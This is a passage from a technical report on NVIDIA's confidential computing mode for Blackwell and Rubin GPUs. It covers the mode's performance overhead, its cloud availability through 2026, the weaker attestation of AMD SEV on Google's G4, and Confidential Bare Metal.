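Each piece of work that the processor submits to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. vLLM, a widely used serving program, submitted about 185 pieces for each step in which a model with 9 billion weights produced its next tokens. That adds

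185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that normally takes 4.5, and output fell by a third. Combining the submissions into CUDA graphs avoids most of the cost. In a simplified test program, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as slow without graphs, but only 4 per cent slower with them.

A second problem is that the GPU sits idle during transfers. Serving programs normally fetch one step's results while the GPU works on the next, but in confidential mode the program has to wait for the transfer to finish. Khan and colleagues moved the wait to a separate thread, which together with other patches removed nearly all of the performance loss on one GPU. Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed in their main test by changing one vLLM setting so that the program no longer tried to overlap transfers with computation.

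These changes were not yet standard in mid-2026, so a company that turned on confidential mode with an ordinary version of the software could lose far more speed than it would expect from NVIDIA's figure.

With several GPUs, NVLink encryption slows communication between them, and better software can't remove that slowdown. Khan and colleagues measured 11 to 18 per cent less bandwidth for direct transfers between GPUs, depending on the method. They report a loss of about 10 per cent for operations such as all-reduce, but the speeds they list work out to a loss of 13 to 16 per cent. Small writes from one GPU to another took four times as long. NVIDIA was therefore roughly right in its forum reply about "near" line speed, but wrong that performance would not degrade.

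How much of this loss a user notices depends on the workload. The GPUs exchange much more data while the model reads the prompt than while it writes each token of the answer. On eight B200s with prompts of 1,024 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14 per cent when it wrote 256 tokens and about 1 per cent when it wrote 2,048. The headline figure of 3 per cent comes from the longer answers.

The loss also depends on how the model is split across GPUs. Khan and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B without tensor parallelism in the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones. The loss fell from 11 per cent with 4,000-token prompts to 2 per cent with 32,000-token prompts. With MiniMax-M2.7 they kept tensor parallelism in those layers, and the loss rose from 9 to 14.5 per cent over the same range.

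NVIDIA's detailed results are less favourable than its headline claim. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with two prompt lengths and seven levels of demand, using patched software. Only two of the fourteen results reached 98 per cent of normal speed, and the average was about 96 per cent.

NVIDIA's results and those of Khan and colleagues are close for similar work. NVIDIA measured a 6.3 per cent loss of speed with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each and 32 requests at once. Khan and colleagues measured losses of 5.2 per cent in one run and 7.0 per cent in another, using a different model and the B200 instead of the B300. They say single runs normally vary by about two percentage points. A loss of a few per cent is a reasonable estimate for a large model on patched software, and 98 per cent of normal speed is close to the best case.

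None of these figures includes the time to start a CVM and load the model. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, into a B300 with vLLM's default method. They reduced this to about 8 seconds by preparing several encrypted sessions in advance and loading parts of the model through them in parallel. Faster loading could matter a great deal to a service that must add machines quickly when demand rises.

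Training loses more performance in confidential mode, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data throughout. Khan and colleagues trained two models of about 40 billion weights on eight B200s and reported losses of 10 to 13 per cent. That range excludes their worst result, in which training one of the models with FP8, a more compact number format, took 24 per cent longer per step in confidential mode. FP8 sped up the calculations but not the encrypted communication, which therefore took up a larger share of each step. They did not test training across several servers, where the data would also have to pass through the bounce buffers.

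## Blackwell and Rubin in the cloud, 2025 to December 2026

By early 2026 NVIDIA's software could protect eight B200s in one CVM, but the largest clouds apparently did not offer this as a public product that year. Google Cloud was the first of them to release a finished confidential Blackwell machine, in August 2026. That machine has a single RTX PRO 6000, a smaller GPU that can't use NVLink.

NVIDIA's B200 and B300 Blackwell GPUs usually come in servers of eight, with AMD or Intel processors. The GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace, NVIDIA's own Arm processor. A full rack, called NVL72, joins 72 of these GPUs with 36 Grace processors. The next version of that rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, has Rubin GPUs and Vera processors. Rubin GPUs also come in servers of eight (NVL8), which can use Intel or AMD processors.

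| Hardware | Ordinary cloud rental | Confidential cloud rental |
|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | Google Cloud GA, October 2025 | Google Cloud preview, 16 June 2026; GA, 7 August 2026 |
| B200 | Google Cloud GA, March 2025 | Corvex, March 2026; none found at the largest clouds |
| GB200 NVL72 | CoreWeave and Google Cloud, early 2025 | None found |
| GB300 NVL72 | Several clouds, later in 2025 | Google Cloud, announced October 2026; no opening date found |
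| Rubin, servers of eight | AWS GA, 1 December 2026 | None found |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | CoreWeave's first customer, September 2026 | None found |

The early GB200 date includes a preview. Google opened its A4X machines that way, according to Techzine's *Google Cloud now offers Nvidia Blackwell-supported instances*.

### Google's G4

Google Cloud previewed its confidential RTX PRO 6000 machine, g4-standard-48, on 16 June 2026 and made it generally available 52 days later. Its confidential H100 machine had taken 97 days from public preview to general availability. The gap between the ordinary and confidential versions also shrank, from 22 months for the H100 to about ten months for the G4.

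NVIDIA's announcements suggest different dates from Google's release notes. Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice president, described the preview during Google's conference in April 2026 (Buck, in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*), two months before it appeared in the release notes. Google may have been testing the machine with invited customers by then, as it had with the H100. The two companies announced general availability again in October, according to ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026), although Google had recorded it in August.

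The G4 is much easier to obtain than Google's confidential H100 machine. Customers can rent it on demand or reserve it in advance, so it suits a service that must run all day. In late July, Google Cloud listed it in 35 zones across 19 regions, compared with three zones for the H100. During the preview, Google Cloud waived its confidential computing surcharge and NVIDIA's licence fee, but both apply from general availability.

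Google's confidential G4 machine can hold a model about as large as Azure's confidential H100 machine could in 2024. Its single RTX PRO 6000 GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory, enough for fewer than 48 billion weights at two bytes each. Google rents ordinary G4 machines with up to eight GPUs, but the confidential version has only one, and customers can't join several of the confidential machines into a cluster.

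ServerNews names three customers, Vertebrae, Polaris Cloud and Confidential Core AI, which use the machine for private conversations, AI agents whose work others can verify, and company AI systems with enforced policies. Google also released open-source software that keeps a user's prompt encrypted until it reaches the protected machine, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026).

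### What the older SEV leaves out

Google's confidential H100 machine uses Intel TDX, but the G4 uses AMD's original SEV. SEV encrypts the CVM's memory but doesn't stop a malicious hypervisor from swapping pages or restoring their old contents.

That could in principle weaken the encrypted link to the GPU, which depends on a counter that NVIDIA's driver keeps in the CVM's memory. The hypervisor could save an encrypted copy of the page that holds the counter, let the driver send a message, and then restore the old page. The driver would then encrypt its next message with the same key and initialization vector. The GPU would reject that message because its own counter had advanced, but the hypervisor would already have both encrypted messages and could combine them to cancel out the encryption.

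An attacker would have to find the right page and restore it at the right moment, and nobody appears to have demonstrated this on a G4. SEV-SNP's reverse map table should prevent it.

The original SEV also provides weaker attestation than SEV-SNP. AMD's security processor measures an SEV guest only while the host is launching it, whereas a running SEV-SNP CVM can request a signed report from the processor at any time and include a customer's nonce in it. Google checks its SEV machines through a virtual TPM that it runs itself, so the customer has to trust Google's word about the CVM. In its list of system images, Google describes those for SEV-SNP and TDX as supporting "isolation and attestation", but those for SEV only as supporting SEV.

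The GPU can still sign its own report, but a G4 can't provide the independent processor evidence that ties the GPU to the customer's CVM. The G4 therefore offers useful protection against a curious administrator, but a customer who wants protection from Google itself is better off with the older H100 machine.

Google hasn't explained why it chose SEV. The G4 uses AMD's Turin processors, and Google already offered SEV on Turin through its C4D machines, which it made generally available in June 2025. It offered SEV-SNP only on the much older Milan processors. NVIDIA's requirements also allow either technology, listing a single host kernel requirement for "AMD SEV/SEV-SNP".

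Using SEV probably saved Google the work of introducing SEV-SNP on a new processor while also adding a new GPU. It may also have made the machine easier to sell, since Google doesn't allow reservations for SEV-SNP or TDX machines. But SEV is a weaker form of protection, so the ten-month gap isn't directly comparable to the H100's 22 months.

### B200s by arrangement

Google had not listed a confidential B200 machine in its release notes by 2 September 2026, more than 17 months after it made the ordinary version generally available.

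On 3 March 2026, Corvex, a smaller cloud provider that specialises in AI, announced a confidential deployment on eight-GPU B200 servers. The deployment used Intel TDX and encrypted traffic between GPUs, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*. NVIDIA had released the software for this only around the turn of the year, so Corvex needed roughly two months to put it into service.

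Corvex said it was among the first companies to reach this stage. A month later, Buck called Google's G4 preview the first confidential offering of Blackwell GPUs in the cloud. Both statements can be true only if Buck excluded smaller providers or deployments without a standard public product. Corvex called its deployment ready for production, which is a weaker milestone than general availability at Azure or Google, where customers can look up a machine type, its price and its regions.

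Spheron, another small provider, offers confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell servers only to customers who reserve them. A partner in the data centre changes the server's settings as part of the reservation, and the mode is off on machines rented on demand. A customer who knows to ask can therefore get confidential B200s through a contract, even though the largest clouds don't list them.

In June 2026 Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute, its system for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, would expand from Apple's own data centres to Google Cloud. Apple designed the system so that even its own staff can't read users' requests. According to NVIDIA, the expanded system uses Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode to run models that Apple and Google built together.

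At the time, ordinary Google customers could get confidential Blackwell GPUs only through the G4 preview, which was not meant for production. NVIDIA doesn't say which GPU model Apple was using or how many were in each machine, so it may have been an early G4 or something larger. Apple probably needed more than the standard G4 offers, because the G4's attestation depends on Google's own software, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that nobody can read the data.

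Apple's agreement is good evidence that Google could integrate the technology for a customer of that size, but it reveals little about how long other customers had to wait. Even Apple's starting date is unclear, because NVIDIA's post describes the GPUs as "now used" but also says they "will support" Apple's service.

In April 2026 Google also used Blackwell's confidential mode to preview its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on Blackwell servers at a customer's site. NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI similarly use the mode to protect model weights on customers' premises. These installations don't need a public cloud machine type, so they could go ahead while public clouds listed almost no confidential Blackwell machines.

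### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026, under the headline *NVIDIA Confidential Computing Expands*, NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal, a way to use confidential computing without a CVM. It is for developers who rent whole servers from other companies. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), the developer installs and controls all the software on the server, and hardware isolation, attestation and access controls are supposed to keep the server's owner out. Three months earlier, NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* had described only CVMs and confidential containers.

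The same announcement extended NVIDIA's support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to Rubin servers of eight with x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. It named several clouds and software companies, but their offers were at very different stages:

| Offer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google G4, one RTX PRO 6000 | On sale since August |
| Google A4X Max, GB300 racks | Ordinary version on sale; confidential version announced without an opening date |
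| Azure | Confidential H100 machine on sale since 2024; no confidential Blackwell machine found |
| CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale | Support announced; no public confidential machine type found |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal |
| Rubin servers of eight | NVIDIA support announced; no confidential cloud rental found |

Google's wording was cautious, with ServerNews reporting that the company "will" be among the first clouds to offer protection for a whole rack, on bare-metal machines such as A4X Max. Azure may be on the list only because of its existing H100 machine, which already counts as support for NVIDIA's technology. Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo also plan to sell certified systems, which would help companies that buy their own servers.

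### What happens without a hypervisor

A4X Max was a natural place to start because customers already rent it as bare metal. Google Cloud gives them direct access to the host's processor and memory "without the Compute Engine hypervisor layer". NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* for its business software likewise lists GB300 NVL72 as "bare metal only".

Grace is an Arm processor, so it also lacks SEV-SNP and TDX, the features that clouds used to build their H100 products. No cloud appears to offer CVMs on it. Adding NVIDIA's confidential mode in the usual way would have required a new processor technology as well as new host software. In October 2025, a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* said that only the small GB10 chip lacked the mode, not the larger Grace Blackwell systems. NVIDIA announced support for the mode on the NVL72 racks a year later.

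Without a hypervisor, a cloud can skip much of the work that held up the H100:

- **Host support for CVMs.** A bare-metal server has no guests to host, so the provider doesn't need SEV-SNP or TDX support in its host kernel.

- **GPU passthrough.** The customer's operating system uses the GPU directly, without QEMU in between.

- **A modified guest system.** The customer still needs a suitable operating system and NVIDIA driver, but the system doesn't have to run inside a CVM.

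- **Dividing the switches.** One customer has the whole machine, so the provider doesn't have to share its GPUs and NVLink switches among several CVMs.

NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* requires the host to check the processor's TEE, secure boot, the IOMMU, memory encryption and the GPU's firmware before a CVM starts. A provider that offers bare metal avoids some of this work. Secure boot and GPU firmware still matter, but the provider doesn't have to make them work with a particular hypervisor.

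The GPU, its firmware, the driver and the attestation service are all still needed. Attestation also has to cover more of the server than it does with a CVM. The customer has to know that the server's boot firmware and remote-management controller are safe, since the provider or an earlier customer could have tampered with them.

Removing the hypervisor also changes whom the system protects against. NVIDIA treats the server's owner as untrusted but the customer's own host software and administrators as trusted. This suits an AI developer that wants to keep its weights from a cloud provider. But the developer can't use it to prove to users that its own administrators can't read their prompts, which a CVM or confidential container makes possible.

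The customer also has to rent the whole machine. A developer whose model fills a rack pays nothing extra, but a company with a small model would pay for GPUs it doesn't need.

### Vera Rubin's rack-wide promise

In January 2026, NVIDIA promised to protect an entire Vera Rubin rack. VentureBeat wrote that the system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and called it the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. In December, NVIDIA still described the rack as a single protected area covering the GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them.

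This would matter most for the largest models. Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, and a model with two trillion weights needs 2 terabytes at one byte per weight. If the model were split between two B200 servers in confidential mode, data passing between them would have to go through bounce buffers. In a protected rack, all 72 GPUs could exchange data over encrypted NVLink.

Vera Rubin racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Azure and Oracle by July 2026, Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported. Customers got access over the following months:

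- **CoreWeave.** Its first customer was Cognition, which makes the software-writing agent Devin. Cognition started its cluster in early September, according to Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*.

- **Oracle.** General availability came on 27 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026).

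- **Google Cloud.** Google planned general availability of its A5X machines for November. The first customer was Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, who created the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026) expected Europe to follow later, while ServerNews described the November launch itself as European.

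- **AWS.** It made two kinds of machine generally available on 1 December, P7-VeraRubin with the full racks and P7-Rubin for models of up to about a trillion weights, according to Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*.

None of these clouds appears to let customers turn on the rack-wide protection. NVIDIA's October announcement included Rubin servers with x86 processors but did not name Vera Rubin NVL72. Google planned rack-wide protection for the older A4X Max rather than A5X. AWS still relies on Nitro instead of rack-wide protection.

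NVIDIA's product page lists Rubin among the supported platforms, but refers customers to a separate list for the exact supported combinations of GPU, processor and software. Google's A5X is a bare-metal machine, so adding confidential mode wouldn't require a new hypervisor. To rely on that mode, a customer with full control of the host would still need firmware and a driver that support the whole rack, and signed reference values to check them against.

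It is too early to call this a longer delay than the H100's. By December 2026, Cognition had been using its rack for only three months. Three months after AWS opened its ordinary H100 machines, NVIDIA had released only trial software for the H100's confidential mode.

NVIDIA seems to have been earlier with confidential support for Rubin servers with x86 processors than it was for the H100. It announced the Rubin support in October, about six weeks before AWS opened its P7-Rubin machines. Its production software for the H100 came about seven months after AWS's first ordinary H100 machines.
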